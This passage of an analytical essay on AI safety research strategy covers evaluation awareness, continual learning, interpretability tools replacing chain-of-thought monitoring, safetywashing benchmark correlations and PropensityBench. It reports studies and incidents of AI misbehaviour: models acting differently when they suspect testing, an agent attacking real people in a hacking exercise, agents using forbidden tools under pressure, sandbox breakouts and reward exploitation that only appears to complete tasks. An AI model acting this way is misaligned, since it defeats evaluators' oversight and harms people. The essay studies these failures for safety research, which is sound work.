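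(*q* − *r*)(*u* − *t*).

With *q* = 0.9, *r* = 0.1, *t* = 1 percent and *u* = 5 percent, a tester would measure 1.4 percent, while the rate in real use would be 4.6 percent. The gap disappears if the model can't tell tests from real tasks (*q* = *r*) or if it behaves the same in both (*u* = *t*). Early models met the first condition without anyone planning it, because they were too weak to notice a test. Anthropic now aims for the second. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

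The evidence on whether models meet the second condition is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models' decisions when they met a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six did worse in tests than in comparable real use, whereas people usually fear that models will do better in tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but a correct description of what the test measured sharply improved its results, and a wrong one sharply worsened them. A model that guesses the wrong purpose may therefore look less safe than it is.

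A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests the opposite. In one environment designed to tempt models, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the results very tentative. The added sentence also specified what the benchmark measured, so these results don't necessarily conflict with those of Hsu and Arnesen.

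Researchers can also intervene inside the model. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes experiments in which Anthropic suppressed features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that some of its good behavior depended on suspecting it was being tested, although suppressing a feature may also disturb other things.

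For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used similar internal evidence and found that awareness of a test was connected to a particular choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic said little about whether those choices became better or worse. Without that information, nobody can correct the measured rate. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model because it mentioned being tested so often.

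A model can also mistake real life for a test. AISI investigated the July 2026 incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during a hacking exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that it believes nothing is real.

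One way to reduce the gap is to make tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that takes real conversations with identifying details removed, keeps the beginning of each, and has the new model continue from there. This brings *q* closer to *r*, but it works less well for new uses because there are no old conversations to start from.

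### Weights that stay fixed

Leading developers publish test results for each version of a model they release. These results remain relevant partly because the model's weights normally don't change after release. A model that learned continually would keep adjusting its weights as it worked. It could learn a company's procedures or remember a correction, but after enough updates the model in use would no longer be the one the developer tested.

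The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what a network learned before. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model write its own study notes about a passage and then train on them. The model then answered 47 percent of questions about the passage correctly without seeing the text again, compared with 33.5 percent after training on the passage alone. But it did worse on earlier passages as the updates accumulated.

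*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, January 2026) reported better results. In the paper's method, one copy of a model is given a worked example and teaches another copy that isn't. The model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones. Learning a few skills in an experiment is still much easier than learning safely from millions of users.

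A model can also keep its old skills but lose its good behaviour. In 2023 Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo further on a harmless set of ordinary instructions, and the share of harmful requests it fully complied with rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent. Current models may be sturdier, but the result shows why a developer would have to test again even after an update unrelated to safety. If 10,000 companies each had a copy that updated daily, there would be 3.65 million versions a year to test. Developers could limit what updates can change, test samples of the copies, and restore an earlier version if something went wrong.

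Fixed weights also help investigators after an accident. Järviniemi and colleagues could put Mythos 5 through simulated versions of the original exercise because the model had not changed since. With a model that keeps learning, investigators would need a copy saved at the right moment. Prompt injection could also become more serious, because a malicious web page that today misleads a model during one task might influence its later tasks as well.

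Agents can already carry lessons from one task to the next by saving notes in files. These notes also change the agents' behaviour after testing, but people can read and delete them, which is much harder with a change spread across billions of weights.

### What could replace the lost safeguards

New tools may recover some of what readable text provided. Hao and colleagues translated some of Coconut's vectors back into tokens and found intermediate results of the calculation. Anthropic has gone much further with ordinary models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool with two parts. The first turns a vector from inside a model into a description in words, and the second is trained to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Both parts are rewarded when the rebuilt vector is accurate,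 which is possible only if the description contains much of the original's information.

Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't write this down. Reading the model's written reasoning could not have exposed those cases, so in this respect the new safeguard is better than the old one. In another trial, agents investigating a model that researchers had deliberately trained to behave badly did better with the tool than without it. *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* (Bergmann, 2026) explains the J-lens, another technique for reading internal states, which Anthropic published in July 2026.

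These tools have a weakness that the Therac-20's fuses did not. Nothing in the training directly rewards a description for being true, and both parts of Anthropic's tool start as copies of the model they examine. A fault in the model might therefore also affect the tool, much as one design mistake defeats three identical circuits that vote. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with independent methods for similar reasons. AECL had also replaced an old safeguard with software that monitored the machine, but that software was part of the same program that contained the fault. The problem persists in other machines. Leveson observes in *The Therac-25*, a review written 30 years after the accidents, that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

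AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. Leading models still write much of their reasoning in words, so for now developers can run the old and new safeguards side by side and check whether tools that read vectors detect what the text reveals. That comparison will become harder as models write out less of their reasoning.

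## Predicting which problems will persist

A safety team choosing what to work on wants to know which problems better models will remove without its help. The argument about the limit of competence covers only a perfectly able system, and impossibility proofs show that some failures will always exist, but not how often they will happen. The team can also compare existing models. If the more capable ones consistently do better on a safety test, further progress will probably shrink the problem that the test measures.

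### Correlating safety with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, applied this idea to dozens of safety tests and models. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Their method had three steps:

1. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled each test so that its scores had the same average and the same spread.
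2. They found the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most from model to model. It captured 70.8 percent of all the variation, so one number described each model fairly well. This number is the capability score. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, for example, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.
3. They ranked the models by capability and again by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

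The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, it is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them differ by one place, so Σ*d*² is 4 and *ρ* is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

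Ren and colleagues give their correlations as percentages. They scored every test so that higher meant safer.

| Test | A safer model... | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Calibration error | has confidence that matches its accuracy | 20.1% |
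| Human-written jailbreaks | resists prompts meant to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP | lacks knowledge that would help with weapons or cyberattacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

(The calibration figure is a correlation with accuracy on one test, not with the capability score.) For comparison, the correlation between scores on the mathematics sections of two American college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT, is 81.5 percent. By that standard, MT-Bench, which people used as a test of alignment, was nearly another capability test. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

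These models date from about 2023 and early 2024, so the figures are out of date, but one pattern in them still looks important. Scores on tests of what a model knows mostly rose with capability, while scores on tests of what it tends to do often did not. ETHICS, which tests whether a model can recognise wrongdoing, is of the first kind. MACHIAVELLI is of the second kind. It records a model's harmful and power-seeking choices in a text adventure, and its correlation with capability was about −50 percent. WMDP measures dangerous knowledge, and its result was predictable without statistics because a model that learns more biology will learn more of the dangerous parts.

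A test's name is a poor guide to which group it belongs to. Two common measures of calibration gave opposite answers. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a model's stated probability and what turned out to be true, had a correlation of 95.5 percent with accuracy, while calibration error had 20.1 percent. The reason is that the Brier score is a sum of two terms:

(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

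A model that is right 60 percent of the time and always reports 60 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, where lower is better. A model that is right 95 percent of the time and always reports 85 percent confidence is less well calibrated, but its score is 0.01 + 0.0475 = 0.0575. Someone comparing Brier scores across models would conclude that calibration was improving when only accuracy was.

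### Small panels and the developers behind the models

Rank correlations from a few dozen models are uncertain. If two scores were unrelated, their correlation across *n* models would still vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1/√(*n* − 1). That is 0.41 for 7 models, 0.20 for 26 and 0.16 for 40. The 78.7 percent correlation for MT-Bench is far outside what chance would produce, but the 20.1 percent for calibration error could easily be due to chance. Models from one company also resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is larger than this formula gives.

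Such figures can depend heavily on which models are tested. In a July 2026 audit, *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues ran agent-safety tests on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. The first seven models appeared to show a trade-off between recognising that a harmless record of an agent's work was harmless and refusing to carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

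They also compared capability, measured by two tests of academic knowledge, with how often models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional dilemmas. Across the first 21 models the correlation was −0.44, so the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse. Adding 19 more models weakened the correlation to −0.16, and among those 19 alone it was +0.07.

The evidence is too weak to count this as good news about newer models. The panel of 40 includes the 21 models that first suggested the pattern, and the 95 percent interval for the change runs from −0.25 to +0.78, which includes no change at all. Wang and colleagues say that their data do not establish a difference between generations. The −0.44 gave weak grounds for predicting that misconduct would get worse with capability, as the −0.16 now does for predicting that it won't.

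Developers' own safety training is a larger difficulty, because it can produce a correlation in which capability plays no part. Suppose one developer does little safety training and makes small models, and another does a lot and makes large ones:

| Developer | Capability rank | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| A (little safety training) | 1 | 30 |
| A | 2 | 25 |
| A | 3 | 20 |
| B (much safety training) | 4 | 80 |
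| B | 5 | 75 |
| B | 6 | 70 |

Across all six models, the correlation between capability and safety is +0.54, but within each developer's range, safety falls as capability rises. Someone who concluded from the positive correlation that progress would fix the problem might advise Developer B to stop its safety training, which is the only thing keeping its scores high.

Real data have some of this structure. Within single companies, Wang and colleagues found some positive and some negative correlations, which averaged close to zero. After they adjusted for capability, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in how models ranked on avoiding blackmail and leaks, and more than half of the variation in resisting jailbreaks. These shares are rough because each company contributed only a few models. But models with similar knowledge scores clearly differed in safety depending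 on which company made them.

Ren and colleagues partly addressed this problem by also testing 27 base models, which have had only pretraining. The correlation for sycophancy in these models was −65.6 percent, almost the same as in chat models. Developers' later training therefore doesn't explain that result, at least for models of that period.

### Two tests of behaviour

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what a model is inclined to do separately from what it is able to do. They gave an agent a task and two tools, told it that both would complete the task, and warned that one was forbidden and would cause serious harm. The permitted tool then failed every time, and the agent received increasingly urgent messages, such as warnings about deadlines or threats to replace it. Using the forbidden tool took no skill, so a model's score should depend on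 its inclinations.

The 12 models used the forbidden tool in 46.9 percent of scenarios on average under pressure, compared with 18.6 percent without it. When Sehwag and colleagues asked directly, the models said more than 99 percent of the time that the tool was not allowed. Use of the forbidden tool was almost unrelated to general ability. Its correlation with scores on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was about 0.10. (The text and the chart caption are inconsistent about whether better models were slightly safer or slightly less safe, but with 12 models, 0.10 is too close to zero for the direction to matter.) OpenAI's o3 used the forbidden tool in 10.5 percent of scenarios and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 79 percent, although both were among the strongest models of their time.

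These models are now old, and the test put them in an unusual situation, since the permitted tool never worked. The result is still evidence against the idea that good behavior comes with general capability. o4-mini's rate of using the forbidden tool rose from 15.8 to 59.3 percent when the tool had a harmless-sounding name, even with the same warning about its consequences. A developer who saw only the lower figure might have thought the problem was nearly gone.

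More recently, Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) tested models' advice in *HearsayBench*. They wrote 400 requests for help from people who can't use options that others take for granted, such as a stateless person who may risk detention by going to the police. Another model scored each answer from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including whether the person could act on the advice and whether it was safe to follow.

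Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on whether people could act on its advice, but 0.09 points lower on safety. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Gemini 3 Flash on both, by 0.61 points on whether people could act on its advice and 0.11 on safety. Iranmanesh and colleagues conclude that safety does not follow from better advice.

Their own table, though, gives a rank correlation of about 0.87 between the two qualities across all 15 models, and about 0.68 without the four weakest. Both descriptions are correct, because a rank correlation uses only the order of the models. Among the other 11, the score for advice people can act on rises by 1.5 points from lowest to highest, while the safety score rises by about half a point, to 3.08 out of 5. If that rate continued, a model whose advice people could always act on would still score only about 3.4 for safety. A forecast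 therefore needs the slope as well as the correlation, because a safety score can rise with every new model and still not reach an acceptable level.

### Trends that reversed

Even a strong trend can reverse. In 2022, researchers offered prizes for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones, a pattern called inverse scaling, and they chose 11 winning tasks.

One winning task asked whether someone had been right to take a bet. Suppose a man takes a bet with a 90 percent chance of losing $900 and a 10 percent chance of winning $5, and he wins. The decision was bad, since such a bet loses about $810 on average, but larger models were more likely to approve of it. In the worked examples included in the prompt, good bets had always won and bad bets had always lost. Judging each bet by its result therefore gave the right answer every time, and the models had apparently learned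 to do that instead of judging it by its odds and stakes.

Performance on most of these tasks eventually improved as models grew, although extrapolating the earlier trend would have predicted that it would keep getting worse. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tried the same tasks on models with up to 540 billion parameters, trained with about five times as much computation as any in the contest. Performance still fell steadily with size on only four of the 11 tasks. It fell and then rose again on six, and rose throughout on one. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had also reversed the trend on the betting task.

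Wei's group suggested that such tasks contain an easier task that looks like the real one. Small models can do neither and guess. Medium-sized models learn the easier task, which makes them confidently wrong, and large models learn the real one. If so, a declining score could mean that models are partway to learning the real task. It could also mean that they are getting better at something harmful, as with dangerous knowledge. A forecaster can't tell which from the scores alone and needs some account of why models fail.

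Ren's group knew that its correlations might not last. When announcing the paper, it noted that TruthfulQA had correlated less with capability among weaker models and that sycophancy might change in the same way. Trends have also reversed for the worse. Training models to reason in text gave people much more to monitor, but some later models became harder to monitor.

These correlations are also limited because they come from systems that developers built in broadly similar ways. They are evidence about what happens when the same kind of system becomes more capable, but they provide very little evidence about what happens when a different design replaces it.

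### Whether today's research will apply to later designs

In November 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for starting work at once on what he called prosaic AI. He meant powerful AI that engineers might build from existing methods, such as neural networks and reinforcement learning, without any new discovery about how intelligence works. He thought the chance of this was more than 10 percent.

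He observed that most proposals for making AI follow human wishes depended only weakly on details such as the architecture. If engineers already knew roughly how to build the system and researchers still couldn't make it safe, waiting to see the finished product wouldn't help them much.

He also put a limit on the value of waiting. If there are several possible designs and each needs a completely different safety method, a researcher who works now on the most likely design, which has probability *P*, is doing useful work with probability *P*. Waiting until the design is known therefore multiplies the value of an hour's work by at most 1/*P*, which is two if the most likely design has a 50 percent chance and five if it has a 20 percent chance. This argument is good when one design is reasonably likely, but weak when there are a hundred candidates or when nobody has yet thought of the right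 one.

Christiano added that existing methods were most likely to matter if powerful AI came soon, and that safety work was also most valuable in that case because there would be less time for it. And if the problem turned out to be impossible, people would need to know early so that they could agree not to build such systems.

His bet on existing methods has done well. Neural networks and reinforcement learning are still central to the strongest systems ten years later. But he expected reinforcement learning to contribute the most, and models instead got their understanding of what people want from pretraining on human text.

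Ren and colleagues instead recommend leaving aside problems that scale will probably fix and working on those that will remain in, or appear with, the next generation of models. They also suggest looking for training methods that make safety rise with capability, because a problem tied to capability in this way needs less attention afterwards. They sharply criticize choosing research by abstract argument, and call alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding machine learning research.

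Their advice works only if the test captures the problem. People who worry about alignment mostly fear what a powerful system would do when its aims conflict with its developers'. MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations, doesn't create that situation. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that if the dangerous cases persist as models improve, current alignment tests miss them. A high correlation may therefore mean either that a problem is going away or that current tests don't measure it.

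### The case that later systems will differ too much

In 2023 the alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis argued that current AI provides almost no data about the systems that people should fear. The classic concern is machines that model the world, plan in private and pursue their own goals, as humans do. Ruthenis accepted that language models showed little sign of this, and concluded that they were a different class of system. On this view, reassuring results about language models are true but do not apply to the dangerous class.

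Ruthenis also thought that the same thing kept language models safe and limited their abilities, so research that removed the limit would remove the safety too. In one scenario, a researcher correctly concludes that current systems are safe, then later makes a small change to the architecture to get past some obstacle. The researcher still thinks of the result as a language model, and nobody notices that the change has removed the property the conclusion depended on. This closely resembles what happened when AECL reused the Therac-20's software without its interlocks.

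Some critics replied at the time that a system no smarter than a person, but a hundred times faster and much cheaper, would transform research, so it would be worth making safe even if stranger systems came later. Another reply was that such a system might plan in written text that people could read. Ruthenis conceded that the original essay's title was perhaps too strong, and restated its main claim that later systems may not share the limits of current systems' thinking.

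Later events count against part of this view. Ruthenis expected language models never to make outstanding scientific discoveries, however large they became, and Alpöge's work with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis is hard to reconcile with that. Ruthenis could answer that training models as agents with reinforcement learning was just the kind of change warned about in the essay. The agents that broke out of sandboxes in 2026 partly support that answer, because danger and ability did appear together. But the new systems were still language models, and much of what researchers had learned from the older ones, including the gap between knowing and acting, still applied. The hope that planning would stay in readable text looks weaker than it did in 2023.

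Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, predicts in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that superintelligence will come from a design that learns more like the human brain and is very different from scaled-up language models. He estimates that more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance disagree. Many of them say, when asked, that the methods could change, but he finds that they answer every other question about the future "as if they expect no such change".

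Readers of Byrnes's essay pointed out that several alternatives to the transformer perform about as well but not much better. This could mean that there is no dramatically better design to find. It could also mean that the alternatives share a limitation because they all learn in the same basic way, which is what Byrnes would expect.

A new design may not take long to arrive. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that needing a new paradigm doesn't mean human-level AI is far away. It supports this with a list of the main discoveries behind today's language models, the most recent of which are modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and chains of thought (2024). This pace also makes safety research harder to plan, since a five-year project that began in 2020 would have spanned two of these changes.

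### What has carried over so far

Learning from human feedback is the best example of a safety method that still worked after the design of AI systems changed. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained small agents in video games and robot simulations by showing people pairs of short clips of the agents' behavior and asking which was better. A second network learned to predict these choices and supplied the reward. Within five years, developers were using the same approach to train language models, which have a different architecture, are thousands of times larger and do a different job.

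The method's main weakness also carried over. In one of the 2017 experiments, people judged on video whether a simulated robot hand had grasped an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. Gao and colleagues later found the same kind of exploitation in language models. Both the method and its weakness persisted because they depended on people's judgements, which the new design still used.

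Experiments on tools that look inside models are rarer. In 2024 Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose of the research group EleutherAI tested three techniques developed for transformers on Mamba and RWKV, which don't use attention. One steers a model by adding a vector to its internal state, another reads off the model's provisional prediction partway through its calculation, and the third looks for correct answers inside a model trained to give false ones. Most of the techniques worked. But Mamba and RWKV learn to predict text through the same kind of training as transformers, so the experiment is better evidence about replacing attention than about a brain-like system.

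A shared architecture doesn't guarantee success either, as the failed attempt to adapt ASIDE's separation of instructions and data to GPT-OSS-20B showed.

How well a method transfers seems to depend on what it requires of the system. Behavioural tests require only a system that can accept a task and act on it, so researchers could run PropensityBench's scenarios on almost any agent. But a test that predicts misconduct in language models might not predict it in a system that learns differently. Techniques for reading internal vectors require a system whose vectors have a structure people can find. Chain-of-thought monitoring is the most vulnerable to a change of design, because it works only on systems that produce a chain of thought.

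Work on language models could also help indirectly. Even if Byrnes is right about the final design, developers will probably use language models to write its code, check its behaviour and watch it in use. Models that report honestly on their own work would then be valuable, because overstated results would be dangerous. The same help would also speed up work on the new design, so this is not a pure gain for safety.

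### When to start on a problem that will probably dissolve

Suppose a team thinks a problem has an 80 percent chance of dissolving within three years, as the next systems arrive. If it persists, solving it will take five years of work. The team costs $2 million a year. It can start now and stop after three years if the problem has gone, or wait three years and start only if the problem remains.

The team will have a solution in year 5 if it starts now, or in year 8 if it waits. If it starts now, there is an 80 percent chance that it will spend three years, at $2 million a year, on a problem that disappears, so the expected waste is 0.8 × 3 × $2 million = $4.8 million. The benefit of starting now depends on when systems that could do the harm come into use, and on how much harm they would do in each year without a solution.

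| Harmful systems arrive | Harm per unprotected year | Unprotected years if the team starts now | If it waits | Expected harm avoided by starting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 4 | $50 million | 1 | 4 | $30 million | Start |
| Year 4 | $5 million | 1 | 4 | $3 million | Wait |
| Year 7 | $50 million | 0 | 1 | $10 million | Start |
| Year 10 | $50 million | 0 | 0 | $0 | Wait |

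The expected harm avoided is the 20 percent chance that the problem persists, times the extra unprotected years, times the yearly harm. In the first row, this is 0.2 × 3 × $50 million, or $30 million, so starting early makes sense even though the work will probably be unnecessary. In the second row, the harm is too small to justify work that will probably be wasted. In the last row, the team can wait to learn whether the problem persists and still finish in time.

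Early work may also fail to carry over to the systems that eventually matter. Let *p* be the chance that the problem persists and *r* the share of early work that still applies. When every year of delay leaves people unprotected, a year of early work prevents *pr* years of harm on average. It also saves *pr* years of later work, so its net cost is only 1 − *pr* of a year's spending. Starting now is worthwhile if

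harm per year / cost per year > 1/(*pr*) − 1.

With *p* = 0.2, if all of the early work carries over (*r* = 1), the harm has to be more than four times the cost to justify starting. If only half carries over, it has to be more than nine times the cost, and if a tenth does, more than 49 times. In the first row of the table the harm is 25 times the cost, so the team should start if it expects half of its work to carry over, but not if it expects a tenth to. The disagreement between Christiano and Byrnes is largely about how big *r* is.

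A solution also does nothing until people adopt it, and adoption took many years for memory-safe languages and parameterised queries. If adoption takes five years, the last row of the table changes. Starting now would protect people beginning in year 10, just in time, while waiting would delay protection until year 13. The expected harm avoided rises from nothing to $30 million.

Faster research could leave little reason to start now. If AI systems let the team do five years of work in one year from year 3 onwards, it could wait until year 3 and still finish in year 4, as the harmful systems arrived. Such a speedup is most plausible for work that a computer can check, like a proof or a translation of code with thorough tests. It is less plausible when the problem is that people can't tell whether an AI system's work is trustworthy, because they would be relying on the kind of system they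 were trying to check.

The calculation also assumes that harm accumulates year by year and that the team can safely find out whether the problem has gone away. If the first serious accident could be irreversible, the team may not learn that the problem persists until that accident happens. The expected loss can then be so large that even a small chance of persistence justifies starting the work, provided it has a reasonable chance of helping.

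The 80 percent is the least certain of these numbers because the correlations behind such estimates have changed so much. But the decision often doesn't require a precise figure. In the first row, if all the early work carries over, the team should wait only if it is more than 96 percent sure that the problem will dissolve.
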